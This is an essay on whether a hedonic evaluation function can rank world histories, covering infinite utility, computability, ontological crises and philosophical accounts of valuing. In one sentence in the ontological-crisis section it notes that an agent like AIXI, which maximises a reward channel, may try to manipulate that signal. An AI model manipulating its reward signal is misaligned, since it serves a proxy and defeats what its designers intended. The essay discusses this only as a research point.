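Economists have another method, the overtaking rule, which compares running totals. One history is better than another if, from some day on, its running total always stays ahead. This ranks 2 units a day above 1 unit a day without discounting. However, the rule does not rank every pair. It places Ana's alternating days neither above nor below a single day at ½ followed by neutral days forever, because Ana's running total is sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

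The overtaking rule also depends on the order of the days. Suppose Ana has two good days at 1, then a bad day at −1, and repeats this pattern forever. Her running total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and keeps rising, so by this rule her life is better than a neutral one. If she instead repeats two bad days and then a good day, her running total keeps falling, and her life is worse than a neutral one. But both lives contain infinitely many good and bad days, so we can pair every day in one with an equally good day in the other, and V was supposed to ignore order. The problem is harder if there are infinitely many people, since people do not come in a natural order.

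Giving up sums does not solve this. In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function for endless histories can meet two modest conditions: a history gets better whenever some days improve and none gets worse, and swapping two days does not change its value.

Their proof resembles Debreu's. It assigns each day a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every such fraction. For each real number r between 0 and 1, h(r) is the history in which the days with fractions below r are good and all the others are neutral. Making one more day good gives a better history with a higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores. If s is greater than r, h(s) has infinitely many good days that h(r) lacks. We can therefore swap two days, without changing the score, so that the extra good day falls on a day that is also good in h(s). Because h(s) is still better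 on infinitely many days, the gap for s lies above the gap for r, and again there are more gaps than fractions. So this problem affects every evaluation function that treats all days alike and counts every improvement, whether or not it measures pleasure.

If every history has a finite total but there is no upper limit to these totals, V can rank all of them. The trouble comes when we take averages over chances. In the St Petersburg game, which Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, describes, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The expected payment is

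½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, but people will pay only a modest amount to play. The traditional explanation is that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. A hedonist cannot say this if the prizes are units of pleasure. If she maximises expected pleasure, she must prefer the game to any guaranteed amount, even though every possible prize is finite. She must also prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it to a million units for certain, which breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

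The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs show how such preferences can lead to a sure loss. Suppose Ana has a ticket for the game and learns that it will give her 8 units of value. She would give up a unit to exchange it for a new ticket, since the new ticket has infinite expected value. She would do the same for any other prize, because every prize is finite. But before she learned her prize, a new ticket minus a unit was clearly worse than the ticket she had. If she knew that someone would offer her the exchange, she would even give up some value to avoid learning her prize.

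We can avoid this by putting an upper limit on the scores. For example, we could score a history with total pleasure T as T/(T + 100), which is always less than 1. This ranks histories exactly as T does, but can lead to different choices under risk. Suppose Ana can produce 100 units of pleasure for certain or take an even chance of producing 300 or nothing. If there is no other pleasure in the world, the certain option has the higher expected score, 0.5 compared with 0.375. If there are already 10,000 units in a distant galaxy, the gamble has a slightly higher expected score, 0.99024 compared with 0.99020. Her choice therefore depends on pleasure she cannot affect, which conflicts with the idea behind adding pleasures together, that each counts separately from the rest.

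This last problem applies only to functions without an upper limit, and only when we use them to rank gambles by expected value. A hedonist could try to avoid it by arguing that the universe has room for only so much pleasure, but she would have to be certain of some particular limit, because even very small probabilities of ever larger totals can still make the expected value infinite.

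## What would the function have to detect in the world?

The formula V(h) = Σᵢ Σₜ uᵢ(t) takes the pleasure of each moment as given. But a complete description of the world might contain only physical facts, such as where every particle is at every moment, and not list Ana's pleasure. Computing V would then require identifying which particles make up Ana, which of her states are pleasures, and how intense those pleasures are. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020), makes the same point about other values. If the universe consists of quarks, and value depends on beauty and consciousness, then the function has to contain a detector for each.

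### Two theories of pleasure

What a pleasure detector should look for depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers identify pleasure with a way of feeling. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, defends the theory that all pleasures feel the same in some respect, and that this shared feeling makes them pleasures. On this theory, enjoying a joke and enjoying a hot bath would share that feeling even if they differed in every other respect.

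Other philosophers identify pleasure with an attitude. If Ana delights in the day, delight is her attitude and the day is its object. On Fred Feldman's version, she can be pleased about something without feeling anything in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* also describes mixed views. On one of them, Ana's bath is pleasant because it is giving her an experience she wants for its own sake.

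On an attitude theory, quenching a thirst and listening to music are both pleasures because we like them, even if, as Parfit and Griffin thought, they have no feeling in common. Euphoria and vague dread are harder to explain this way, because they don't seem to be about anything. Attitude theorists can answer that these states are about things in general, or about one's whole life.

The two theories can give the same brain different scores. The numbers in this table are invented:

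| Ana's moment | Pleasant feeling | Attitude to anything | Attitude to her experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys a hot bath | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| She is parking the car, glad that Ben has passed his exam but feeling nothing much | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| She feels the same warm glow in a second bath, but mildly dislikes it because she is ashamed of being idle | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Someone who thinks pleasure is a feeling might deny that the last case is possible, because a glow that Ana dislikes would no longer feel pleasant. That would bring the totals closer, but they would still differ because of the car.

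The theories also need different measures of intensity. If pleasure is a feeling, its intensity is how strongly Ana feels it. An attitude theorist who says pleasure need not be felt has to define its intensity another way, perhaps as how much she would give up to keep the experience going. The detector would then have to work out what her brain would do if someone offered her a trade, and experienced utility would begin to look like decision utility. Attitude theorists also have to say how to measure duration. For example, if Ana is glad all year that Ben has recovered from an illness, they have to decide whether her gladness counts while she is asleep.

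Under some attitude theories, the function would have to detect facts outside the brain. The encyclopedia suggests that Al Gore might for a time have enjoyed winning the 2000 presidential election, which he did not win. Feldman has described a version of hedonism that adjusts the value of a pleasure according to whether its object is true. Under that version, two identical brains could have different scores if one person had won the election and the other had not.

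A few philosophers argue that pleasures are so varied that there is no such thing as pleasure. If they are right, the detector finds nothing and V assigns 0 to every history. Critics of hedonism have argued that some things surely have value, so if pleasure does not exist, value must come from something else. A hedonist can reply that pleasure comes in several basic kinds, but she then needs a detector for each kind and a way to put them all on a common scale.

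### Reductive utility

Demski argues against a view that he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. Worlds are physical configurations of the universe. There is some basic stuff, such as quarks, and the facts about it are logically independent of one another and together settle everything else.
2. A function from worlds to real numbers represents a rational person's preferences.
3. This function is computable.

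The second tenet implies that someone who knew all the physical facts could not be uncertain about value. Hedonists can accept this if they think physical facts settle what people feel. If they think feelings are additional facts, they can include them in the description of the world. V would then not need a detector, but nobody could work out V's value from the physical facts alone.

To see what the third tenet requires, we can treat a history as an endless string of 0s and 1s, in which each digit records whether some fact holds. A function of these strings is computable if a program can take any string and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the correct value, and stop. A program that stops has read only finitely many digits. If it reads a million digits to get within 1 unit of the correct value, it will print the same number for every history that starts with those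 digits, so the values of these histories can differ by at most 2 units, whatever happens later. The same reasoning applies to smaller margins, so details far enough along the string can change the value only slightly.

The plain hedonic sum doesn't meet this condition for endless histories, even if we consider only those with finite totals. After the program has read a million neutral days, a later day could still be worth 10 units. Discounting would help, because if each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the day before and every day is worth between −10 and 10, everything after day 688 changes the total by less than 1 unit. The problem also disappears if every history ends and has a finite description, because the program can then read the whole description.

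Demski considers why someone might want a utility function to be computable. People have to use their values in their thinking, and if the function is a module somewhere in the brain, the brain must be able to run it. One reader of his essay replied that we often pursue things we cannot evaluate. For example, a general can't calculate the probability of winning the war, but he can see that one move makes victory more likely than another. Demski answered that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learn such shortcuts from feedback, and that someone or something must compute the value at some point to provide that feedback.

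Computability is also a topic in formal decision theory. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild has worked on a computable version of the theorem about preferences between lotteries. Computability is a reasonable requirement for a function that is supposed to guide people's choices. The requirement has less force for a claim about goodness, because one history could be better than another even if no procedure could show that it is.

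### The button

Demski's main example is a preference that no computable function can represent. You can press a button on any day you like. The history is worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. Waiting one more day never lowers the value you can still get, but if you wait forever, you end up with −10.

We can write each day without a press as 0 and the day of the press as 1. A program could search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. If you never press the button, the program will search forever.

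A cleverer program would not help. Suppose it printed a number within 1 of −10 for the string with no 1 in it. It would have to do so after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand. A history in which you first press the button on day 1,001 starts with the same thousand digits, so the program would print the same number for it, even though that history is worth 10.

Someone who accepts reductive utility might be glad to exclude this preference, along with other paradoxes such as the St Petersburg game. Demski thinks that if the preference is legitimate, we have a reason to abandon reductive utility. People do seem to have preferences like it. For example, someone may want her language never to die out, which no finite period of survival can guarantee.

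### Scoring propositions instead of worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, probabilities and values belong to propositions, such as "Ana swims on Saturday". If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" has to satisfy

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will swim on Saturday and a 0.3 chance that she will stay at home instead, and she gives swimming a value of 10 and staying at home a value of 0. The value of "Ana swims or stays at home" is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. It is closer to 0 than to 10 because she thinks she is more likely to stay at home than to swim.

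We can also divide "Ana swims" into a swim in a warm sea and a swim in a cold one. If each has a probability of 0.1, values of 14 and 6 would fit, because they average 10. We could then divide the warm swim by who comes with her, and so on. In this framework, a world would be a proposition that left nothing undecided. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that there are no such propositions, because we can always add more detail.

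The usual approach is to start with the values of worlds and calculate the value of a proposition by averaging over the worlds where it is true. Jeffrey and Bolker require only that the values of propositions be consistent with one another. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

These values depend on what a person believes. If the chance that Ana will swim rises to 0.6 and the chance that she will stay at home remains 0.3, the value of "Ana swims or stays at home" rises from 4 to about 6.7, even though she likes swimming no more than before. The number measures how welcome the news would be to her. The framework is therefore a plausible model of what people care about, but not of how good a history is, because a history's goodness doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks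 it is.

A hedonist can still use the framework. Schwarz mentions the idea of treating outcomes as "value-level propositions" in Jeffrey's theory. For a hedonist, one such proposition could be that the history contains 21 units of pleasure in total, which leaves out everything she considers irrelevant. But she needs to know what counts as pleasure to understand this proposition, so she still needs a detector.

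The button is easier to handle when we score propositions. Suppose you initially think there is a 1/4 chance that you will press it on day 1, a 1/8 chance for day 2, a 1/16 chance for day 3, and so on. These add up to 1/2, leaving a 1/2 chance that you will never press it.

| Days passed without a press | Chance that you will ever press it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
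| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so it is better to press it immediately. Working this out takes only a little arithmetic each day, although no program can compute the value of every complete history. Demski does not claim to have solved the underlying paradox. If waiting had some benefit, someone could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that she would eventually press it.

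### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI, raised several objections to Demski's essay in the discussion of it and in a later review. She agrees that a function of microscopic facts is a poor model of what people care about. But she thinks we can keep utility functions by defining them on a description of larger things, such as people. Physics can then add detail to that description without changing what the function is about.

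Demski answered that people don't have one such description. An economist and a hippie divide the world into different things, and someone drawn to both outlooks has to work out how their values fit together. He sees no reason to assume that this ever produces a fixed list of things for a function to take as input. Someone may also value beautiful things that nobody ever sees, and it is unclear what kind of object that value is about. Kosoy replied that she can't make sense of such a value until someone explains what counts as a "thing". She would treat people as having partly coherent preferences that change over time, and doesn't expect us to learn from the mathematics of rational choice how they should change.

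She also doubts that we need uncomputable functions. With preferences like the one about the button, there may be no best plan. For example, if pressing it on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, each day would be better than the day before, but never pressing it would be worth −10. Demski wants to allow these preferences because some people might have them, and would accept a plan that falls short by no more than a set amount. Pressing the button on day 100 gives 9.99, which is only 0.01 below 10, a value no plan can reach.

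In her review, Kosoy adds that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at most a hint of a solution, because we would still need to know what language the propositions are in and how observations change their values. She also considers the framework unnecessary, because a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with changes in physics and keeps a utility function. She admits that this theory has drawbacks.

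She also changes the button example to show that scoring propositions may not make values computable. Suppose someone chooses a computer program by tossing coins, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any pattern of presses over the first thousand days. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected value is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy either.

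This example weakens Demski's computational argument for Jeffrey and Bolker's framework but does not refute the framework itself. In a reply to another reviewer, Demski conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining separate points. We can define both beliefs and values on propositions, without worlds, and take no position on computability.

### When the description of the world changes

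A function's input can also become undefined when we learn more about the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If they replace its model of the world with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model at all. The machine then can't identify which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", a philosophical word for the things a description of the world includes.

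His solution is to translate values from the old model to the new one. Suppose U gives values to the states of the old model, and a map φ matches each state of the new model with states of the old one. The value of a new state s is then the value of its match, U(φ(s)). If s matches several old states with different probabilities, we average their values, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tested this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor with four places, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looked for a map that would allow each model to predict the results of moves and observations in the other. The best map from ten attempts was:

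| New corridor | Old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The machine should therefore stand at the right end of the new corridor, as most of us would have said. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third place. The five new places would then be worth 0, 0, about 0.5, 1 and 0, so the machine should go to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end. The map gives a higher value to the new place that fits the second description, but nothing in the old goal shows which description mattered.

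De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. He also notes that people face ontological crises. Relativity causes one for the idea of a world state, because there is no single fact about which distant events happen at the same moment. The hedonic total is still defined, because we can add up Ana's pleasure along her own time and Ben's along his, without asking what he was feeling at the moment she was swimming.

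In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are about latent variables in people's own models of the world, which are quantities that a model includes but that nobody observes directly. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One of the worlds has a genocide in an obscure country. He probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world about as high as one without the genocide, even though he would prefer the latter.

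His preference is therefore about whether people are actually being killed, not about the pictures or his opinion of the two worlds. But his idea of a person comes from his model of the world, and a better model might contain nothing that corresponds to it.

Suppose Ana lights a candle every week so that her grandmother's soul will be at peace. If there are no souls, no arrangement of particles can give her what she wants. We could score every history as a failure in this respect, leave the value out, or replace it with something similar, such as remembering her grandmother. Ana might have a view about which option to choose once she stopped believing in souls, but her present value doesn't determine the choice.

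### Is pleasure better protected?

A hedonist can argue that changes in our description of the world threaten pleasure less than they threaten souls, friendship or beauty. Ana did not infer her toothache from a theory, so it would still hurt if she discovered that her tooth consists of quantum fields. Beauty is more vulnerable if it is supposed to exist without anyone seeing it, because a new description might contain nothing for the word to refer to.

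De Blanc discusses a way to avoid ontological crises that looks similar to hedonism. We can define a machine's goal by the signals it receives, since the possible signals stay the same when its model of the world changes. For example, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI tries to maximise the numbers in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a substitute for the changes in the world that the designers want, and the machine may try to manipulate it. A hedonist would reject that objection to pleasure because she does not think pleasure is a substitute for anything.

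But this protection covers only Ana's own pleasure. Hedonic utilitarians add up everyone's pleasure, and Ana cannot feel Ben's. She has to infer it from his face, his words and what she knows about people. *the pointers problem distilled*, a summary of Wentworth's argument, lists someone's internal experience of happiness as one of the things that matter to us but that we can never get as data. Nearly every term in V is therefore a latent variable for Ana. Friendship may be easier for others to detect than pleasure, because much of it consists of visits, letters and help that they can see.

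Ana also can't learn which physical process her pleasure is just by feeling it. She may be certain that her bath is pleasant, but a function of particles still needs a rule that connects the pleasantness to something in her brain. We would use the same rule to determine whether that pleasantness occurs in Ben or in a fish. People who agree about all the physical facts could disagree about this rule.

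Even pleasure could be subject to an ontological crisis. Suppose brain scientists discovered that the pleasant feeling and the attitude of liking were separate processes that nearly always occurred together. Ana would have to decide which one she had been calling pleasure. Remembering her past pleasures would not help much, since almost all of them involved both processes, just as the third place in the old corridor was also the place next to the right end.

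## What do people mean when they say they value something?

Ana says that she values honesty, her friend Ben and the wood behind her house. She doesn't assign numbers to them or compare histories of the world. An evaluation function might still be a good model of what she means. Whether it is depends on how people use the word "value", and they use it in several ways.

### Ideals, cherished things, features and priorities

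Ana lives by the ideal of honesty. She tries to tell the truth, feels ashamed when she doesn't, and minds when people lie to her. She can do all this without thinking that honesty matters more than everything else.

She cherishes the wood. She walks in it, clears litter from the paths, and would grieve if somebody cut it down. Planting a more beautiful wood ten miles away would not make up for the loss, because she loves this wood in particular, much as she loves Ben.

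People also value features that make things good. A walker values lightness in a rucksack, and a tenant values quiet in a street. Hedonists use the word in this sense when they call pleasure a value, since they think pleasure is what makes a life good.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes up a distinction from the anthropologist David Graeber. "Values" in the plural are people's ideas of what is ultimately good or proper in life. "Value" in the economist's sense is how much people want something, as measured by what they would give up to get it. A buyer might pay £40,000 for the wood, but Ana's attachment to it may have no price.

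Psychologists assign numbers to several separate values. The best-known theory, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In Smart and colleagues' summary of the theory, values are beliefs, closely tied to emotion, that guide people's actions. Every culture shares the same basic set, but people differ in how important each value is to them. An adult's values tend to stay the same over time.

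In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important 56 or 57 items, such as "honest" and "social power", are as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1, for something opposed to their values, to 7, for something of supreme importance. A person's score for a basic value, such as benevolence, is their average rating of its items, which for benevolence include "honest". A later questionnaire uses short portraits, such as a person who thinks it is important to be rich, and people rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble each one.

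Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. Suppose Ana rates benevolence 6 and achievement 3, and her average rating is 4. Ben rates them 4 and 1, and his average is 2. After subtracting, both have +2 for benevolence and −1 for achievement. They have the same priorities, but we can't tell whether Ana cares more about benevolence than Ben does. Hedonists have a similar problem when they lack a common unit of pleasure.

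The scores don't rank histories either. Suppose Ana can spend an hour either finishing a report that will win her a promotion or helping Ben carry one chair upstairs. She might reasonably choose the report, even though she rates benevolence higher, because so little benevolence is at stake. To predict her choice, we would need to know how much success at work she would give up to help Ben by a given amount, which the survey doesn't measure.

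Hedonism, in Schwartz's sense, is a concern with one's own pleasure. A hedonic utilitarian who cares equally about everyone's pleasure could rate hedonism low and universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people, very high. Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic", meaning that it recognises only one fundamental value, because an order of importance settles conflicts among its ten values. This seems wrong, because ranking the values doesn't reduce them to one.

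The table compares these uses with an evaluation function.

| Use | What someone values | Does it have a number? | What she does about it | Does it cover everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal | Honesty | No | Tries to live up to it | No, it is one consideration among several |
| Something cherished | A friend, a wood | No, though some cherished things have a price | Looks after it and grieves if she loses it | No |
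| A feature that makes things good | Lightness in a rucksack, pleasure in a life | Sometimes, if the feature comes in amounts | Looks for things that have it | Only if no other feature matters |
| A psychological priority | One of ten broad aims, such as security | Yes, a rating of its importance | Gives it weight in her choices | No, it competes with nine others |
| An evaluation function | Whole histories | Yes, one for each history | Nothing, until we add a rule such as "maximise it" | Yes |

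### One consideration and the overall verdict

When people call something a value, they usually mean that it is one consideration among several. An evaluation function gives an overall verdict that takes all of them into account. *Separability* describes a tenant who cares about the size, location and rent of a flat. A flat of 40 square metres gets 1 for its size, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent of £500, for a total of 2. Space, a central location and low rent are among her values, while the total is the evaluation function's verdict on the flat.

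The verdict doesn't have to be a sum of scores for each feature. Suppose she prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Adding fixed scores for size, location and rent can't produce this ranking, because taking £100 off the rent would add the same amount to both flats. She still values low rent, since she always prefers to pay less for the same flat, but no single number represents what low rent contributes to the verdict.

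As with stretches of time in a life, a verdict on an option can be the sum of separate scores for its attributes only if the attributes two options share never affect which is better. Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is also sufficient if the ranking is complete and transitive and there are at least three attributes, although the theorem needs a further technical condition when there are too many combinations to list. Sums are also much easier to store, because with ten attributes that an option either has or lacks, scoring every combination takes 1,024 numbers, while adding separate scores takes only ten if a missing attribute counts as zero.

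The value of honesty may depend on the situation. If Ana tells Ben that his novel is dull, her honesty may be worth a great deal while he is revising it and very little on the day of his mother's funeral. Ana could still have an evaluation function that ranks all the histories in which she tells him, even if it gives honesty no fixed score.

Sentences such as "pleasure is good" have the same gap between consideration and verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on value theory notes that if Sue and Huw are both good dancers, we can ask which of them is better. But if pleasure and knowledge are both good, it makes little sense to ask which is better until we know how much of each we are comparing. One explanation is that "pleasure is good" means more pleasure is better, other things being equal. Another is that pleasure is a value, and things are better when there is more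 of whatever is a value.

A hedonic utilitarian doesn't need the phrase "other things being equal". If one history has more pleasure than another, after subtracting the pain, it is better, whatever their differences in honesty or beauty. Ana can say, "I value honesty, but this time kindness mattered more." A hedonic utilitarian can't say that something else mattered more than the total of pleasure. She can only say that a larger amount of pleasure elsewhere outweighed one person's pleasure.

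Someone whose preferences depend only on amounts of pleasure may still not rank outcomes by total pleasure. An exercise in *Separability* describes someone who cares how much pleasure she and three friends feel, but wants them all to feel the same amount. She prefers 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2, 8, and prefers 8, 8, 8, 8 to 8, 8, 8, 2. Her lists contain only amounts of pleasure, but she also cares whether those amounts are equal, which the hedonic sum ignores because it only adds them up.

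Some philosophers have argued that there must be a single fundamental value, because if pleasure and knowledge are both good, something more basic has to explain why. A pluralist, who believes in several fundamental values, can answer that every theory starts from something and hers just starts from more things. She can also say that knowledge is good even when nobody enjoys it. Someone who thinks only pleasure is fundamentally good has to deny this or find some pleasure that the knowledge brings. A pluralist can still have an evaluation function if her values can always be weighed against each other, as the tenant's can.

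### Does it make sense to call a history good?

Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, argued that a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind, such as a good knife, a good stomach or a good burglar, and never simply good. He contrasted "good" with "red". One person may see that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. By pooling their information, they learn that it is a red car. They can't learn that it is a good car this way, because nobody can see that it is good without knowing what it is. "Big" works like "good", which is why a big flea is not a big animal.

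We therefore need a noun that supplies a standard of goodness, and Geach thought "event" and "thing" are too empty to do this. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. Geach considered it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event. If "history" is as empty as "event", it is also senseless to ask whether h₁ is better than h₂, and V does not measure anything.

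Philippa Foot made a related objection in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). She thought that utilitarianism is hard to resist once we accept that some states of affairs are better than others overall, so she questioned whether the phrase "a good state of affairs" has a clear sense. In ordinary life, whether we call an outcome good often depends on whose side we are on. If Ana and Ben bet on different horses and Ana's wins, she can call the result a good thing and he can call it a bad thing without contradicting her.

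Foot did find a use for the idea of a "best state of affairs" inside morality. Benevolent people want others to do well, so they have reason to call it better when fewer people suffer. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice restricts what a benevolent person may aim at. We can't use the idea to criticise justice from outside morality, because it gets its meaning from a morality that already includes justice.

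One consequentialist reply to Geach is that his tests show that "good" often depends on a noun, but not that it always does. A landmine that never fails is a good landmine, yet many people would say it is bad that it exists, without meaning that it is a poor landmine. Geach could answer that they mean it is bad for the people who live nearby.

That answer gives the consequentialist another way to define V. She can add up what is good for each person. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls attributed this view of plain goodness to utilitarians. The view has to specify whose good counts, though. Wearing a particular outfit in the sun may be bad for your tan line, but nobody wants to include tan lines in the sum. Hedonists have a clear answer, which is to count only things that can feel. Adding is still an extra step, because two people can each be better off without there being any further thing,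 the world, that is better off.

Geach also remarks in a footnote that we should expect a good world from a good Creator, and "world" is a noun that would suit the consequentialist. If "world" can supply a standard there, "history" might supply one too. Hedonists then say that the standard is pleasure. Grammar doesn't settle whether they are right, so if we disagree with them, we will need an argument about what matters.

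His point about nouns does expose a mistake in one quick argument for consequentialism. The argument is that we should always do the best act, so we should do whatever has the best results. Opponents of consequentialism can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because an act might be good by a standard other than its results. A can opener, for example, is good if it opens cans well, whatever effects its existence has on the world.

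A consequentialist can answer Foot with a case that does not involve justice. Suppose an earthquake in a distant country killed ten people but could have killed a thousand. Surely it was better that it killed ten, even from the point of view of someone who could do nothing about it. Foot can agree, and say that this is the judgment of a benevolent person. V would then describe what a benevolent person aims at. That may be enough for someone who accepts V as a ranking and has other views about right action. But on Foot's account V is no longer an overall verdict, because it reflects only one virtue among several.

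### Valuing a friend

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that a person who values friendship sees reasons to be a good friend by being loyal, keeping in touch, and caring about how her friends are doing. She may also be glad that other people have friends and want to make new ones, but this is not the main part of valuing friendship. If Ana betrayed Ben's confidence to make friends with three of his colleagues, we wouldn't admire her for valuing friendship.

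A consequentialist can reply that this objection applies only to a crude function. If V only counts friendships, three are better than one. A better function would also depend on how deep and loyal the friendships are, and might give Ana's three new ones a low score because she got them through a betrayal. This reply fails if the new friendships are as good as the old one, and Scanlon would still deny that betraying Ben was a way of valuing friendship.

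In another reply, Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist can judge how to live by what leads to the best outcome, without consulting that standard in daily life. People who constantly calculate outcomes make poor friends, so they may do less good than people who are simply devoted to their friends. Railton's consequentialist stays devoted to her friends, and would change her way of life only if she came to think it wasn't morally defensible.

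This is a good defence of V as a standard of goodness, but it means that V is not what Ana has in mind as a friend. In an example by Michael Stocker, a man thanks his friend for visiting him in hospital and learns that the friend came out of duty. The visit would be just as disappointing if the friend had come to increase total pleasure. Railton can avoid this problem because his visitor comes for the patient's sake. But then the patient is what she values, and V only explains why it is good that she values him.

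Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) begins with the variety of our attitudes. We love friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. Someone who uses a friend as a tool has the wrong attitude towards her, and valuing her more highly as a tool would not correct it. Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) lists similarly varied ways in which people realise their values: achieving goals, observing principles, nurturing relationships and cherishing objects.

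Anderson also thinks we usually care about states of affairs because we care about the people, animals and things in them. Ana wants Ben's toothache to stop because she cares about Ben. The hedonic sum seems to reverse this order. It gives Ben's relief the same value as equal relief for anyone else, and Ben matters only because he can feel pleasure and pain.

Consequentialists can accept that different things call for different attitudes, but we still have to choose between histories that contain both friends and paintings. If Ana can rescue either Ben or a Vermeer from a fire, knowing that she should love Ben and admire the painting doesn't help her choose. We could call one history better than another if it is fitting to prefer it, whatever attitudes are fitting towards the things in it. Fitting-attitude accounts of goodness similarly define "good" as what we ought to desire.

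As the encyclopedia notes, the difficulty is saying who ought to have the desire. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine that could save either Ben or a stranger. It may be fitting for each one's mother to prefer the history in which her own child lives. To get a single V, the consequentialist has to ask what someone with no special ties would prefer. Anderson can reply that this leaves out most of what the two mothers value.

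According to Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing", to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be open to various emotions about it, to regard those emotions as appropriate, and to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Ana may believe that chess and music are equally valuable but value only music. She is upset when a concert is cancelled and takes that as a reason to look for another, but she wouldn't mind if a chess tournament were cancelled. Two people could therefore agree about the value of every history and still value different things.

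Raibley also thinks that valuing is partly emotional, but he requires a stable attitude, such as liking or caring, rather than a belief that the thing is objectively good. The person must take this attitude to represent who she is and who she wants to be, and it must influence her emotions and her thinking about what to do. These conditions separate values from urges. Someone may want to knock down icicles, or feel compelled to wash her hands, without valuing either activity. Decision utility can't distinguish values from urges, because both affect her choices.

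A consequentialist can reply to Scheffler that V measures how good histories are, not how people feel about them, and that people can respond to good things in many ways. This is true, but it gives up the claim that V describes valuing. Suppose Ben moves to Canada, where he will be much happier. Ana thinks that this is better overall, and she also grieves. A hedonist will count her grief as pain and find that the total has still gone up. Ana may agree, but she doesn't think her grief is a mistake, and a single higher number for the new history doesn't show that she has lost anything.

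Rich accounts of valuing can still lead to numbers. Raibley describes a theory in which a person is better off when she realises her values through her own activity, and worse off when she fails. Each success or failure counts in proportion to how important the value is to her at the time. If friendship has an importance of 8 for Ana and music 5, a week in which she helps Ben and ruins a concert is worth 8 − 5 = 3. (Many supporters of the theory would also subtract any pain or anxiety, and Raibley goes on to revise it.) The 3 measures how well the week went for her, not what she cared about that week, which was Ben and the concert.

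### What preferences leave out

Economists and AI researchers often try to avoid these complications by replacing values with preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this loses the content of the values. They call preference a thin concept because, mathematically, it only ranks one option above another and leaves out what makes that option better. Honesty and helpfulness are thick concepts, because calling a remark honest or helpful both describes and praises it.

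Suppose Ana would rather tell Ben that his novel is dull than praise it. She may be honest, want to help him improve it, or be jealous. All three motives produce the same preference here, but they can produce different ones in other cases. If the novel were brilliant, an honest Ana would say so, but a jealous Ana might not. We can't predict what she would prefer then from her original preference unless we know the reason for it.

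A utility function doesn't provide the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, but her purchases also fit a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. That function is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow. We reject it because we already have some idea of what people care about.

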